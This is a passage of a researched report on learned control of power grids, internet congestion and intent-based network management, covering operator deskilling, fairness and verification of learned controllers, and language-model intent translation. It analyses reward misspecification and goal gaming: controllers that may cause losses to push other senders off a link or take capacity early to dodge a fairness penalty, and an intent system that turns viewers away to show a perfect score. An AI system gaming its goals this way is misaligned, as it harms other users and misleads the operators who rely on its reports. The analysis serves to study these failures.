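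The task force concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 could have prevented the wider blackout. Operators can disconnect demand within minutes, so they could have waited until shortly before 16:00 to decide. That gave them about an hour after the first line tripped, more than the 35 minutes of warning that the designers of RTE's competition considered ideal. An override could have helped, but the operators did not know they needed one.

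A learned controller might not have changed this, because it could have missed the same problems if it had used the same data as the alarms. A separate monitor that checked whether the alarm software was still running would have addressed the fault more directly.

#### Twenty-seven seconds in Iberia

The expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, published its factual report on the Iberian blackout in October 2025. Operators saw both periods of oscillation and responded, partly by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines within Spain. These actions dampened the oscillations but also raised the voltage.

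At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, removing about 355 MW of generation. More power plants disconnected over the next 20 seconds, and the voltage kept rising. The Iberian grid lost synchronism with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19 and had collapsed by 12:33:24. Operators had 27 seconds between the first large loss and the collapse. Automatic schemes that cut off demand operated but could not stop the collapse either.

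Even skilled operators could not have helped by overriding the controls in those 27 seconds, and the useful decisions had to come much earlier. According to the Spanish government's June 2025 investigation, the Spanish TSO arranged after the oscillations to start a gas-fired plant in the south to help control voltage, but the quickest one available needed about an hour and a half to start. To have it running at 12:33, someone would have had to order the start by about 11:03, an hour before the first oscillation.

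During the final seconds before a blackout, safety depends on protection settings, automatic controls and the reserves that people arranged beforehand. Deskilling would therefore do most harm earlier, in planning and when the first warnings appear, while operators still have time to choose. In the Iberian blackout, for example, operators had to recognize that a remedy for oscillations would add to the voltage problem.

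### Ways to keep operators in practice

Simulator training is the most common reply to the deskilling argument. It lets operators safely practice responding to a blackout, and Marot, Rozier and colleagues recommend regular training together with manual problem-solving. Bainbridge had already noted the main weakness of simulator training, which is that it can't include faults nobody has anticipated.

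Evidence from aviation supports both points. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots simulated emergencies. The pilots responded well when an emergency unfolded as it did in their regular training, but more slowly and less consistently when the same kind of emergency came unexpectedly or in an unfamiliar form. This suggests that grid operators should practice with unannounced and unfamiliar faults, including failed alarms and wrong advice. The study does not show how long the benefit of such practice lasts.

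A second option is to have operators run the system by hand from time to time. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. With GridOptions, operators could make their own plan on some evenings before anyone opens the tool. This would take extra time and might produce a somewhat worse plan, but the simulator used for the nightly check would still catch most overloads.

The direct evidence for this option is weak. The pilots in the 2014 study kept their hand-flying skills with little practice, which suggests that a small amount may be enough for physical skills, but we can infer little from it about diagnosis. The Polish results are discouraging, if the fall in detection was real, because doctors still did 47% of their examinations without the AI after it arrived and their detection rate fell anyway.

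The third response is to have operators propose a plan before the software shows its own. They then have to search for a solution themselves, and a large difference between the two plans gives them a reason to look more closely. Leyli-Abadi and colleagues suggest something similar for GridOptions. The current tool takes the weaker step of offering several plans with their advantages and disadvantages. Its designers expect this to reduce both overreliance and excessive distrust, but the user study did not test that.

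Experiments have tested ways to reduce overreliance on AI advice, though none with grid operators. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose changes to meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants liked the designs less, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy demanding thought. The experiment measured single decisions, so it does not show that participants kept or gained any skill.

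Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, did measure skill afterwards, in an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practicing mathematics. Students with an ordinary AI chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without one, but scored 17% lower on an exam taken without help. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed this harm. The students were learning a skill for the first time, so the result is more relevant to trainee operators than to the senior staff who use GridOptions.

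Asking operators to propose a solution before they see the tool's suggestion is practical when planning the evening before, because the tool has about an hour to compute and nobody has to switch anything yet. After an unexpected fault, the extra minutes could use up the time left to decide. TenneT could therefore require operators to go first in day-ahead planning but show them the tool's suggestion immediately in an emergency, provided that they had practiced often enough beforehand to judge it.

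## Learned control of sending rates on the internet

A computer sending data over the internet changes its sending rate many times a second. People can't review each change, as a grid operator can review a suggestion for the next day, so they can only decide in advance how the computer should behave, including how it should share a link with other people's traffic. Several research teams have trained controllers to set sending rates since 2018, but until recently the rewards used in training counted only the sender's own traffic.

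### How senders share a link

Data travels over the internet in packets. When packets reach a link faster than it can forward them, they wait in a queue called the buffer, and once the buffer is full, the link drops the rest. The receiver acknowledges the packets that arrive, so the sender can measure delay and loss, but it usually has no information about the link's capacity or who else is using it. Congestion control is how each sender uses these measurements to choose its rate. If every sender kept speeding up, buffers would fill and much of the traffic would be lost, so the network works only if senders limit their rates.

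The classic rule is to raise the rate steadily until a packet is lost, then cut it by a fixed fraction. Suppose two senders fill a 100 Mbps link, one at 80 Mbps and the other at 20. When the link drops packets, both halve their rates, to 40 and 10. Both then speed up by the same amount until the link is full again, at 65 and 35. The next round brings them to 57.5 and 42.5. The gap halves every time, so the two approach equal shares without exchanging any information.

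Cubic, the default in Linux, is a refined version of this rule. Its main weakness is that it treats every lost packet as a sign of congestion. Mobile connections also lose packets for other reasons, and Cubic then slows down unnecessarily.

### Aurora's inputs, action and reward

Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, trained a small neural network called Aurora to do better. Aurora divides time into short intervals and uses three measurements from each:

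- **Latency gradient:** whether delay is rising or falling.
- **Latency ratio:** the current delay divided by the lowest delay seen so far on that connection.
- **Sending ratio:** packets sent divided by packets acknowledged.

From the last ten intervals, the network computes a single number $a_t$, which changes the sending rate $x$:

$$x_t=\begin{cases}x_{t-1}(1+0.025\,a_t) & a_t\ge 0\\ x_{t-1}/(1-0.025\,a_t) & a_t<0\end{cases}$$

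An output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5%, and an output of −1 lowers it by about 2.4%. The reward is

$$r = 10\times\text{throughput}-1000\times\text{latency}-2000\times\text{loss}$$

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of the packets sent. One extra packet per second is therefore worth as much as 10 milliseconds less delay, or half a percentage point less loss.

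Aurora was trained in a simulator with one sender on each link, but it worked well on links more than 20 times as fast as any it had trained on. *Fair-Aurora* (Mbrice and Liu, 2026), a student project, rebuilt Aurora in a simplified simulator and tested it alone on a link that switched between 20 and 40 Mbps. The rebuilt version used 94% of the link's capacity, compared with 66% for Cubic.

### Two senders on one link

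For a lone sender the reward is reasonable. With two senders it leaves out something important. Suppose a link can carry 400 packets per second, and the delay is 0.1 seconds with an empty buffer and 0.2 seconds with a full one. This made-up example scores both senders with Aurora's formula:

| Situation | Throughput of A and B | Latency | Loss | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
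| Both send 200 | 200 and 200 | 0.1 s | 0% | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| A speeds up to 300 | 240 and 160 | 0.2 s | 20% | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| B backs off to 100 | 300 and 100 | 0.1 s | 0% | 2,900 | 900 |

When A overloads the link, its score first drops by 100 points. But if B uses a conventional algorithm and halves its rate after the packet loss, A ends up 1,000 points ahead of where it started. A's reward is too narrow because it leaves out the drop in B's rate, just as a cooling reward is too narrow if it counts the chillers but not the server fans.

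Jay and colleagues warned that a controller trained alongside conventional traffic might learn to cause losses on purpose, to make the other senders back off. Aurora trained alone, so it could not have learned to do this, but it also had no practice in sharing a link with other senders.

Adding the two rewards together would not favor the equal split, since the total is 3,800 for both the equal split and the 300/100 split. Every packet counts the same in the formula, whoever sends it. If each extra packet from a sender counted for less than the one before, as in a reward based on the logarithm of throughput, the total would be higher for the equal split.

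### Tests with other traffic

Experiments with two Aurora senders gave mixed results. In *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021), two of them in a simulated data center never settled into a stable division of the link. Mbrice and Liu found fairly even sharing, which they measured with Jain's fairness index:

$$J=\frac{(\sum_i x_i)^2}{n\sum_i x_i^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the throughput of sender $i$ and $n$ is the number of senders. The index is 1 when all senders have equal shares. With two senders, it is 0.5 if one has all the throughput and about 0.61 if they split the link 9 to 1. Two Aurora senders had an average index of 0.90.

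Aurora got 9.5 times as much throughput as Cubic when the two shared a simulated link. That ratio overstates the harm to Cubic, which did badly on these links even when it ran alone. Sharing a link with Aurora reduced Cubic's throughput by 24% on average, and the rest of the gap was capacity that Cubic would not have used anyway.

Mbrice and Liu also tried subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a sender exceeded its estimated equal share. At the best setting, the index for a modified and an ordinary Aurora was 0.88, slightly worse than for two unmodified ones. A stronger penalty lowered it to 0.64. They suspect that the controller had learned to take capacity early, before a second sender arrived and the penalty applied. Against Cubic, the penalized version was more aggressive than the original, whereas quadrupling the weight on loss cut the harm to 12%. They trained each version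 only once, so small differences mean little, but the larger ones show that a fairness term can easily make sharing less fair.

The most thorough comparison is by Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*. They ran 6,270 connections over 404 hours on an emulated network, which sends real packets through simulated links. They left out Aurora because it had performed poorly in their earlier tests. The table covers three newer learned controllers and BBRv3, a hand-written algorithm from Google. In the table, a small buffer holds 0.2 times the data needed to fill the path, and a large one holds 4 times that data.

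| Controller | Two of the same kind | One against several Cubic senders, small buffer | One against several Cubic senders, large buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Often worse than 2 to 1 with a medium buffer | Up to about 100 times a Cubic sender's share | Less than a Cubic sender |
| Sage | Mostly even | Between 1 and 100 times | More even, but less so as Cubic senders join |
| Astraea | Very even within its training range | At least 10 times | Less than a Cubic sender |
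| BBRv3 | Uneven with a large buffer | 2 to 3 times | More aggressive still |

The same controller could starve ordinary traffic on one link and give way to it on another, depending on the size of a buffer that the sender cannot see. With a medium buffer, Orca dominated Cubic if it started first but shared the link fairly if it started second, because the link was already in use and Orca could not measure its delay when empty.

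BBRv3 also took more than its share, so unfairness is not unique to learned controllers. Engineers can trace BBRv3's behavior to particular rules, such as how long it probes for more capacity, but they can only offer plausible explanations for a neural network's behavior.

The learned controllers' one clear advantage was that random packet loss hardly affected them. But when capacity and delay changed every ten seconds, all of them did worse than Cubic and BBRv3. Astraea, for example, compares the current delay with the lowest it has measured. If the route becomes longer, it wrongly treats the added delay as congestion and slows down.

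### Orca and its successors

Orca's designers kept Cubic in the loop. Cubic adjusts the congestion window, the amount of data a sender may have in transit, after every acknowledgment. At longer intervals a learned controller multiplies Cubic's window by a correction:

$$\text{window}=2^{2a}\times\text{window}_{\text{Cubic}},\qquad -1\le a\le 1$$

The correction can shrink the window to a quarter or enlarge it fourfold. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) describes the reward as essentially throughput minus a penalty for loss, all divided by delay. Like Aurora's reward, it contains only the sender's own measurements. The designers expected Cubic to provide fairness, but a fourfold correction is large enough to override it. Cubic is neither a fallback controller nor a safety shield here, because the learned part sets the final window.

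Yang and colleagues also found faults in Orca unrelated to sharing. Random errors of up to 5% in the measured delay could make Orca leave much of the link unused. In a test without added errors, Cubic computed windows of more than 100 packets on a nearly empty link, and the learned part kept cutting them to below 50.

Among later designs, Sage learned from records of existing algorithms and got extra reward for sharing evenly with Cubic. Astraea put fairness directly into the reward and trained several senders together. Astraea's approach worked best among senders of the same kind, as the table shows, but only under conditions similar to those in training. Its designers' tests had shown almost perfect sharing. Mazilu and colleagues suspect that the links in those tests used fair queuing, in which the link itself divides its capacity equally, because the published configuration files switch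 it on. Much like a safety shield, fair queuing limits a greedy sender regardless of the reward that sender was trained on.

The third approach handles fairness outside the learned part of the controller. Tian, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Fairness Generalizability for Learning-based Congestion Control with Jury*, identify a conflict in the earlier designs. To share fairly, a fast sender has to behave differently from a slow one, so the neural network needs the sender's throughput as an input. But training on links of up to 100 Mbps doesn't cover the throughput of a 350 Mbps link, and on such a link Astraea's fairness broke down. When they retrained Astraea without that input, it hardly learned to share.

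Jury, a learned controller, splits the choice of sending rate between a neural network and a fixed formula. The network's only inputs are changes in delay and loss, which are the same for every sender on the link, and its output is a range of rate changes. The formula then picks a value from that range, choosing more cautious changes for senders that already occupy more of the link. Jury estimates a sender's share from how its throughput responds when it changes its rate. On a full 100 Mbps link, a sender with 90 Mbps that sends 10% more gains less than 1% in throughput, while a sender with 10 Mbps gains about 9%.

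Tian and colleagues report that Jury shared bandwidth fairly on links with varied characteristics. In separate performance tests, it did well at capacities from 5 Mbps to 10 Gbps. Mazilu and colleagues wanted to include Jury in their comparison but had no code or clear procedure for reproducing its results.

### Searching for broken rules

Experiments cover only the situations that someone thinks to try. Formal verification treats the neural network as a set of equations and has a solver look for any input, within stated ranges, that leads to a forbidden output. If the solver finishes without finding one, no such input exists within those ranges.

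Eliyahu and colleagues (2021) checked four properties of Aurora in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*. "Good conditions" here means no packet loss and almost minimal delay. "Heavy loss" means that at least half the packets are lost while delay stays low, as happens on links with very small buffers.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| In good conditions, the rate eventually changes | No violation within 10 steps |
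| In good conditions, the rate eventually rises | Violated: the rate falls to the minimum and stays there |
| Under heavy loss, the rate falls at once | Violated: the rate stays the same |
| Under heavy loss, the rate eventually falls | No violation within 8 steps; longer searches ran out of time after 24 hours |

The network violated the same two properties at every stage of training, so more training did not help. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward was responsible, since it penalizes some bad outcomes heavily and others hardly at all. They also caution against reading too much into the violations, because they checked a close variant of Aurora. The solver could not handle one of Aurora's mathematical functions, so they replaced the function and retrained the network.

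Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method from short sequences to runs of unlimited length. They proved that the rate eventually falls under heavy loss, a proof that took about 4.5 hours of computing. They also proved that the rate eventually rises in good conditions, although the other study had found a violation of this property. The two teams may have checked differently trained copies. Amir and colleagues found that copies of Aurora with the same training data and similar rewards could fail on quite different inputs. A proof for one copy is therefore weak evidence about another, and operators would have to repeat the check after every retraining.

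In the most recent study, *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) compare the neural network's outputs for two nearly identical inputs. For instance, a slightly better delivery rate should not turn a decision to speed up into a decision to slow down. They checked this property, a similar one for delay, and a third for small errors in any measurement. All three held when each input could vary over 70% of its range, but failed over the full range.

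The 70% result covers only about 4% of all input combinations, because this version of Aurora had nine inputs and each was limited to 70% of its range ($0.7^9\approx0.04$). Over the full range, two of the three solvers ran out of time and the third found the violations.

Network size is the main obstacle to checking these controllers. The Aurora network that Eliyahu's team checked had 48 neurons, and the 2026 version had three layers of 128 neurons each. Amir and colleagues wrote in 2021 that industrial networks with millions of parameters were too large to check. Designers can make checking easier by choosing smaller networks. When Zangooei and colleagues halved the number of layers in a video controller, the number of checks that ended without an answer fell by up to 45%, and the controller performed about as well as before.

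Yang and colleagues verified the controller during training instead of afterwards. At each step, their method calculates the range of outputs the controller could produce for a range of inputs, and lowers the reward if that range extends beyond the permitted one. When applied to Orca, the method reduced the longest queueing delays by up to 78% while using a similar share of the link's capacity.

None of the properties in these studies involves another sender. A controller could satisfy all of them and still take 300 of the 400 packets in the example above. Checking fairness would require a model of several senders reacting to each other, which is a much larger problem for the solver.

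### Puffer's trial with video viewers

Most of these results come from simulated or emulated links. Stanford University's Puffer study tested learned control on real viewers, though for the related task of choosing video quality. A video player downloads a few seconds of video at a time and has to choose a quality for each piece. If the quality is too high for the connection, the video stalls.

Pensieve uses reinforcement learning to choose the bitrate of streamed video. Its designers trained it in simulation and reported gains of 12–25% over earlier methods. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019) compared it with four alternatives on a public website that streamed live television. The site assigned each session to a method at random, and viewers did not know which one they had. The main analysis covers 458,801 streams and 8.5 years of viewing time, all from 2019.

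| Method | How it chooses | Time stalled | Picture quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | Simple rule based on how much video is waiting to play | 0.19% | 16.8 dB |
| Pensieve | Neural network trained in simulation | 0.17% | 16.5 dB |
| MPC | Planning with a simple forecast | 0.25% | 16.8 dB |
| Robust MPC | The same, with a cautious forecast | 0.10% | 16.2 dB |
| Fugu | Planning with a learned forecast | 0.12% | 16.9 dB |

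Pensieve did not beat the simple rule. It stalled slightly less but showed a slightly worse picture, and the difference in stalling is too small to distinguish from chance. Yan and colleagues calculate that even a year of viewing per method would not be enough to reliably detect a 20% difference in stalling. The earlier claims of 12–25% improvements came from tests lasting hours or days.

The researchers attribute Pensieve's lost advantage mainly to simulations that lacked the variety of the real internet. Its reward probably contributed too, because it counted the amount of data per second of video, while the trial measured picture quality, which does not always improve with more data. The researchers otherwise gave Pensieve a good chance, asking its designers for advice and training six versions before choosing one.

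Fugu, the researchers' own design, did well on both measures. Its neural network only predicts how long each piece will take to arrive, and a conventional planning program makes the choice. BCOOLER similarly used networks to predict and a fixed procedure to choose. Fugu also learned from Puffer's own traffic instead of a simulation. The trial therefore supports training on data from the system where the controller will be used, and gives no reason to reject learning altogether.

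A separate test at Facebook supports this finding. Pensieve's designers tried a similar controller on the company's video traffic and, according to Yan and colleagues, raised the data rate by 1.6%. That is a real gain at Facebook's scale but far smaller than the simulations had suggested.

### Production use and supervision

Conventional algorithms still dominate. In October 2025, Mazilu and colleagues described Cubic and BBR as widely deployed, and learned congestion control as being in its early days and needing substantial research before it could yield deployable solutions. Aurora, Orca, Sage and Astraea are best understood as research prototypes. The Facebook test applied learned control to live video traffic, but to choose video quality rather than to set sending rates.

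Supervision would be difficult even if the controllers improved. The owner of a server can switch it back to Cubic at any time, but has little reason to do so if the learned controller is taking too much bandwidth, because the owner's measurements show fast downloads and satisfied users. The people whose connections slow down can't see which sender is responsible and have no way to stop it.

Jay and colleagues suggested an automatic fallback to a conventional algorithm whenever network conditions differ too much from those in training. This could catch failures like Astraea's on unfamiliar links, but not a sender that takes too much bandwidth under familiar conditions. To detect this, someone has to measure the other connections too, and the operator of the shared link is in the best position to do so.

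## Stating goals as intents in network management

Network engineers traditionally set traffic priorities by configuring routers and switches one at a time. In intent-based management, they state the outcome they want, and software works out the steps. In *AI in intent-based networking (IBN)*, de Looper describes an engineer typing "prioritize video traffic in downtown Seattle" and the system turning that sentence into thousands of configuration changes. This leaves most of the decisions to the software.

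### What counts as an intent

Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Intent-Based Networking*, define intent as the goals a network should meet and the outcomes it should deliver, but not the method. Their document, RFC 9315, reflects the consensus of a research group on network management. It is not a standard, but later work takes its terms from it. The authors distinguish intent from older ways of instructing a network:

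| Form | What the operator writes | Seattle version |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | An outcome that the system must keep up | "Prioritize video traffic in downtown Seattle" |
| Service model | A description of a service for a customer | "50 Mbps for this broadcaster at these 12 addresses" |
| Policy | A rule with an event, a condition and an action | "When a downtown link is over 80% full, move video to the fast queue" |
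| Configuration | A setting on a device | "On router 14, put traffic from this address in queue 0" |

A policy specifies the response to an event but does not record the result the operator wanted. A policy that moves video to the fast queue will keep doing so even if this stops helping. An intent-based system should detect that video still stalls and try something else. A service model records what a customer ordered, but the provider has to build the logic that keeps the service running.

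Companies use the word "intent" loosely, and Clemm and colleagues warn of "intent-washing", where old interfaces get the new name. Even the Seattle request is a borderline case, because "prioritize" already suggests a method. The desired outcome is presumably that people downtown can watch video without interruptions. The operator could also achieve that by adding capacity, without taking any away from other users.

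### From a sentence to a running network

With the conflict check that de Looper places before deployment, the cycle has six steps:

1. **Capture.** The system takes the request and asks about anything it cannot work out. Clemm and colleagues expect this to take several rounds.
2. **Translation.** Software turns the agreed request into settings, such as a list of cells (the areas that individual antennas cover), a rule for recognizing video, and a queue to put it in.
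3. **Conflict check.** The system compares the new settings with the existing ones and with the available capacity. A hospital may already have a claim on the fast queue, for example.
4. **Deployment.** The settings go out to the routers, switches and antennas.
5. **Assurance.** The system keeps measuring whether the network delivers the outcome, and corrects it if not. An intent normally stays in force until someone withdraws it, so this step can last for years.
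6. **Report.** The operator gets the results in the terms of the request, for instance "video met its target in 38 of 40 cells", instead of thousands of queue counters.

These steps form two loops. In the inner loop, software translates and deploys the intent, measures the results and makes adjustments without human involvement. In the outer loop, the operator reads the report, judges whether the intent has had the desired effect, and changes it if necessary. The inner loop takes the intent as given, so only the operator, in the outer loop, can correct a mistake in the intent itself.

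### Expectations, targets and priorities

A computer cannot check whether a network has "prioritized" something until someone defines the word in numbers. TM Forum and 3GPP, the two telecom bodies behind the autonomy levels, have published models for doing this. In *Towards zero-touch autonomy*, Njah, Jaafar and colleagues count them among the organizations that have shaped the field most.

3GPP's specification for intent-driven management divides an intent into expectations. Each expectation names an object, such as a group of cells, and one or more targets for it. A target consists of a quantity, a condition such as "is greater than", and a value. Contexts limit where or when the target applies. Each intent also has a priority relative to other intents. The network reports whether it has fulfilled each part of the intent.

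TM Forum likewise treats an intent as a collection of expectations, which can include requirements, goals and constraints. Its model has separate types of expectation for what the system should deliver, what properties the result should have, and what the system should report back.

In 3GPP's form, the Seattle request might have 40 cells as its object, "video data rate is greater than 5 Mbps" as its target, and weekday evenings as its context. A measurement of 3 Mbps would then clearly be a failure. But someone still has to choose the numbers, and a rank for the whole intent does not determine which of its targets to relax first.

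### What the Seattle request leaves out

Radio capacity is limited, so giving more to some users at a busy time means giving less to others. The request does not mention them. It leaves at least these questions open:

- **Which video?** It could mean films on phones, video calls or security cameras. It could even mean a television crew's live feed. Yoffe, Omodara and Trinh (2026), in *Real time device prioritization using network APIs*, describe giving chosen devices priority to protect broadcasts of that kind.
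- **Whose traffic gives way?** Software updates can wait until night, but a card payment cannot.
- **At what hours,** and until what date?
- **Down to what floor?** Other users might accept slower downloads but not a dead connection.
- **What happens to emergency calls?** The operator surely wants them protected, and for that reason may not think to mention it.
- **Where does downtown end?** Cells do not follow neighborhood boundaries.

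A more careful version, with invented numbers, could look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Goal | In each cell, at least 95% of video sessions get 5 Mbps or more |
| Scope | Streaming and video calls on phones, in 40 listed cells |
| Hours | Weekdays from 5 to 10 p.m., until March 31 |
| Who gives way | Software updates and backups first, then other downloads |
| Limits | Every other active user keeps at least 2 Mbps; emergency calls keep their reserved capacity |
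| If the goal is out of reach | Lower it to 4 Mbps and tell the operator |

A system could still follow this text and defeat its purpose. Suppose a cell can carry 400 Mbps. Emergency services have 20 Mbps reserved, and 50 other users need 2 Mbps each, which leaves 280 Mbps for video. On a busy evening 70 people want to watch something:

| What the network does | People watching | Rate for each | Sessions that meet the goal |
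|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the capacity equally | 70 | 4 Mbps | 0% |
| Turns 14 people away | 56 | 5 Mbps | 100% |

The system meets its goal and respects every limit by turning 14 people away, and the operator's report shows a perfect score. The system never has to use the 4 Mbps fallback, because the goal can be reached without it.

The operator can prevent this by adding a rule that the network may not refuse video sessions to meet the goal. The network then cannot give everyone 5 Mbps, so the goal falls to 4 Mbps and all 70 people can watch. Counting refused sessions as failures, without this rule, would lower the score for turning people away to 56 out of 70, or 80%, and show the operator that something is wrong. But equal sharing would still score 0%, so a system that maximizes the score would keep refusing people.

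This is the same problem as reward misspecification, except that the faulty goal is written in words and tables instead of as a reward. The corrected version probably has other gaps. For instance, it measures data rate instead of picture quality, as Pensieve's reward did.

### Experiments with language models

Older intent systems mostly offered templates or recognized fixed keywords. Language models can accept free text, and several teams have tested how well they translate it. *NetIntent* (Hossain and Aljoby, 2025) compares 33 openly available models and then builds a complete system around the best ones. *IntAgent* (Soliman, Refaey and colleagues, 2026) connects a small model to a simulated 5G network. *Agentic AI Empowered Intent-Based Networking for 6G* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses three cooperating agents to choose radio spectrum and computing sites for new services.

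| Study | Task | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and Aljoby | Turn a sentence into a traffic rule | 33 models with up to 35 billion parameters, plus three with 70 billion | Best models: 83% and 96% on two controllers without examples, 100% on both with three examples |
| Hossain and Aljoby | Find conflicts between two rules | Mostly the same | Best model on one controller: all 10 conflicts, no false alarms |
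| Soliman and colleagues | Carry out an operator's request | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Two successful demonstrations, no accuracy rate |
| Jiang and colleagues | Plan a service from a description | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Average match with an expert's plan of 0.67 out of 1 |

#### Writing traffic rules

Hossain and Aljoby tested models on two widely deployed controllers, the central programs that direct a network's switches. Showing a model a few worked examples mattered more than its size. One model with 7 billion parameters went from 0% to 72% on one controller when given three examples. On the other controller, a 22-billion-parameter model trained for programming did better than all three 70-billion-parameter models. The tests were small, however. The published percentages are consistent with 25 test cases for one controller and 18 for the other, so a single error lowers a score by 4 to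 6 percentage points.

More importantly, the requests were hardly intents. One was to forward traffic that enters port 1 of switch 2 to port 2. Under RFC 9315 this is configuration, because a person has already decided which device should do what. The perfect scores show that models can format such decisions correctly, which saves work, but the Seattle request would require models to make the decisions themselves.

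Hossain and Aljoby also reran an earlier test, NetConfEval, with requests that come somewhat closer. In one, traffic from Istanbul should reach a certain range of addresses via Rotterdam, over two paths. The best models got more than 99% of the fields right. That score counts each field separately, so a single wrong address barely lowers it but could send the traffic to the wrong place.

#### Finding conflicts

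Overall accuracy is an even poorer guide for conflict detection. On one controller, only 4 of the 50 rule pairs conflicted, so a model that never reported a conflict was 92% accurate. Another model also scored 92%, but it found all four conflicts and raised four false alarms, a result an operator would much prefer. Other models reported a conflict for every pair, which is as useless as reporting none.

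Hossain and Aljoby's finished system uses the model that made no errors on the other controller but missed one of the four conflicts on this one. Both sets contain few conflicts, so these results are weak evidence of how often the model would miss one in a large network.

#### Carrying out requests with an agent

In the more relevant of their demonstrations, Soliman and colleagues asked the agent to raise the data rate for "streaming" by 20% from 4:27 to 4:30 p.m. on weekdays. The agent found the current setting, checked that the increase was feasible, calculated the new rate and scheduled the change. The request named the service, the amount and the exact minutes, so the agent had little to guess. The network had only ten simulated phones, and no one else's traffic had to be reduced. Even so, the researchers report that the model regularly made things up and took many unnecessary steps on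 simple tasks.

#### Interpreting what the operator wants

Jiang and colleagues' 6G study comes closest to real interpretation of intents. It covers 12 scenarios, such as video streaming at a stadium, smart meters in a suburb and a rural ambulance. In each, a coordinating agent consults one specialist agent on radio spectrum and another on where to process the data, then combines their advice into a plan. Four of the 12 plans fully matched an expert's, and the other eight matched partially.

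A single agent without specialists scored 0.62 and a rule-based program 0.46. The gap between 0.67 and 0.62 is one half-point in one scenario, so it is weak evidence for using several agents. The gap to the rule-based program is more convincing because the researchers found its cause. The program recognized "ultra-low latency" but not "real-time responsiveness", which means much the same thing.

Most of the partial matches also had a common cause. The instructions for one specialist described regional data centers as "acceptable" for services that tolerate some delay. The model treated these as a last resort and kept choosing scarce, fast sites close to users, even for services that did not need them. The researchers replaced "acceptable" with words such as "prefer" and "avoid" and added worked examples. The score rose to 0.71, the equivalent of one more full match. They project that it could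 reach 0.92 but did not measure this.

An engineer could also have read "acceptable" either way, but would probably have asked what it meant or known that fast sites are expensive. The ambiguous word was in the standing instructions, which apply to every request, so it caused the same mistake repeatedly.

All of these models are much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, and newer models will make fewer mistakes in format and vocabulary. But the Seattle sentence doesn't specify whose traffic should give way, so even a perfect model would have to guess, look for the answer elsewhere or ask.

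### Invalid output, wrong meaning and drift

The experiments mix faults that need different checks. A translation can be invalid, so the equipment cannot use it. It can be valid but not match what the operator wanted. Or it can be right at first, but the network later stops delivering the intended outcome, which Clemm and colleagues call intent drift.

| Fault | Seattle example | What can catch it |
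|---|---|---|
| Invalid output | The rule lacks a required field | Schema check |
| Wrong meaning | The rule puts video ahead of emergency calls | Network verification or the operator |
| Drift | A new antenna opens downtown and is not on the list of cells | Assurance |

A schema check compares the output with the format that the equipment expects. In Hossain and Aljoby's system, the check returns any error to the model with one more worked example. If the model keeps failing, the next-best model takes over, and if all the models fail, the system hands the request to a person. The check catches invalid output reliably and with little computation, but it can't detect a correctly formatted rule that does the wrong thing, such as slowing down emergency calls.

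Network verification works out what a set of rules would do to traffic. Hossain and Aljoby describe Batfish, which analyzes configurations before deployment, and VeriFlow and NetPlumber, which check each change as it happens. These tools can find traffic that loops or disappears, and they can check requirements that someone has stated, such as that emergency calls always get through. They cannot determine what the operator meant by a word, for example that "video" referred to the television crew.

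Assurance takes over once the rules are in place. In Hossain and Aljoby's system it works as follows:

1. Check that the rule is still installed and unchanged, and reinstall it if not.
2. Send test traffic that the rule should affect.
3. Compare the counters before and after. For a rule about priority, at least about 98% of the expected data must have passed through the right queue, at close to the expected rate.
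4. If the test fails, ask a language model for likely causes and carry out a fix from a fixed list, such as raising the rule's priority.
5. Test again, and call the operator after a set number of failures.

Making the model choose from a fixed list limits what it can do when nobody is watching, but the researchers give no success rate for these repairs. The test traffic also has a weakness, because the system designs it to match the installed rule. If the model has mistaken the neighborhood, the test video will go to the wrong one, get priority there and pass. Only measuring what viewers downtown receive would reveal the mistake.

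### Advice on stating goals, and how well it holds up

The literature on intents contains much advice that would apply to any agent that runs infrastructure. Most of it is sensible, but each piece has a weakness.

**Intents should include measurable targets.** Without the 5 Mbps target, nobody could tell whether the Seattle intent had failed. But a system can meet a target at other people's expense, as happened with the 14 viewers who were refused. Soliman and colleagues' request specified a precise data rate but didn't mention viewers, so it could succeed while every film still stalled. A target is safer when it is accompanied by a count of the people it leaves out.

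Stating limits separately from goals keeps the system from trading emergency calls for better video. The limits still need careful wording. In one of Clemm and colleagues' examples, the network should maximize its use of capacity even if service suffers somewhat, unless service has fallen 20% or more below its historical average. If the system calculates that average from the previous month only, service could get 15% worse every month without crossing the limit, and after three months it would be at 61% of where it started. A fixed baseline avoids this. Making the list of limits complete is harder, as the long discussions behind BCOOLER's 83 constraints showed.

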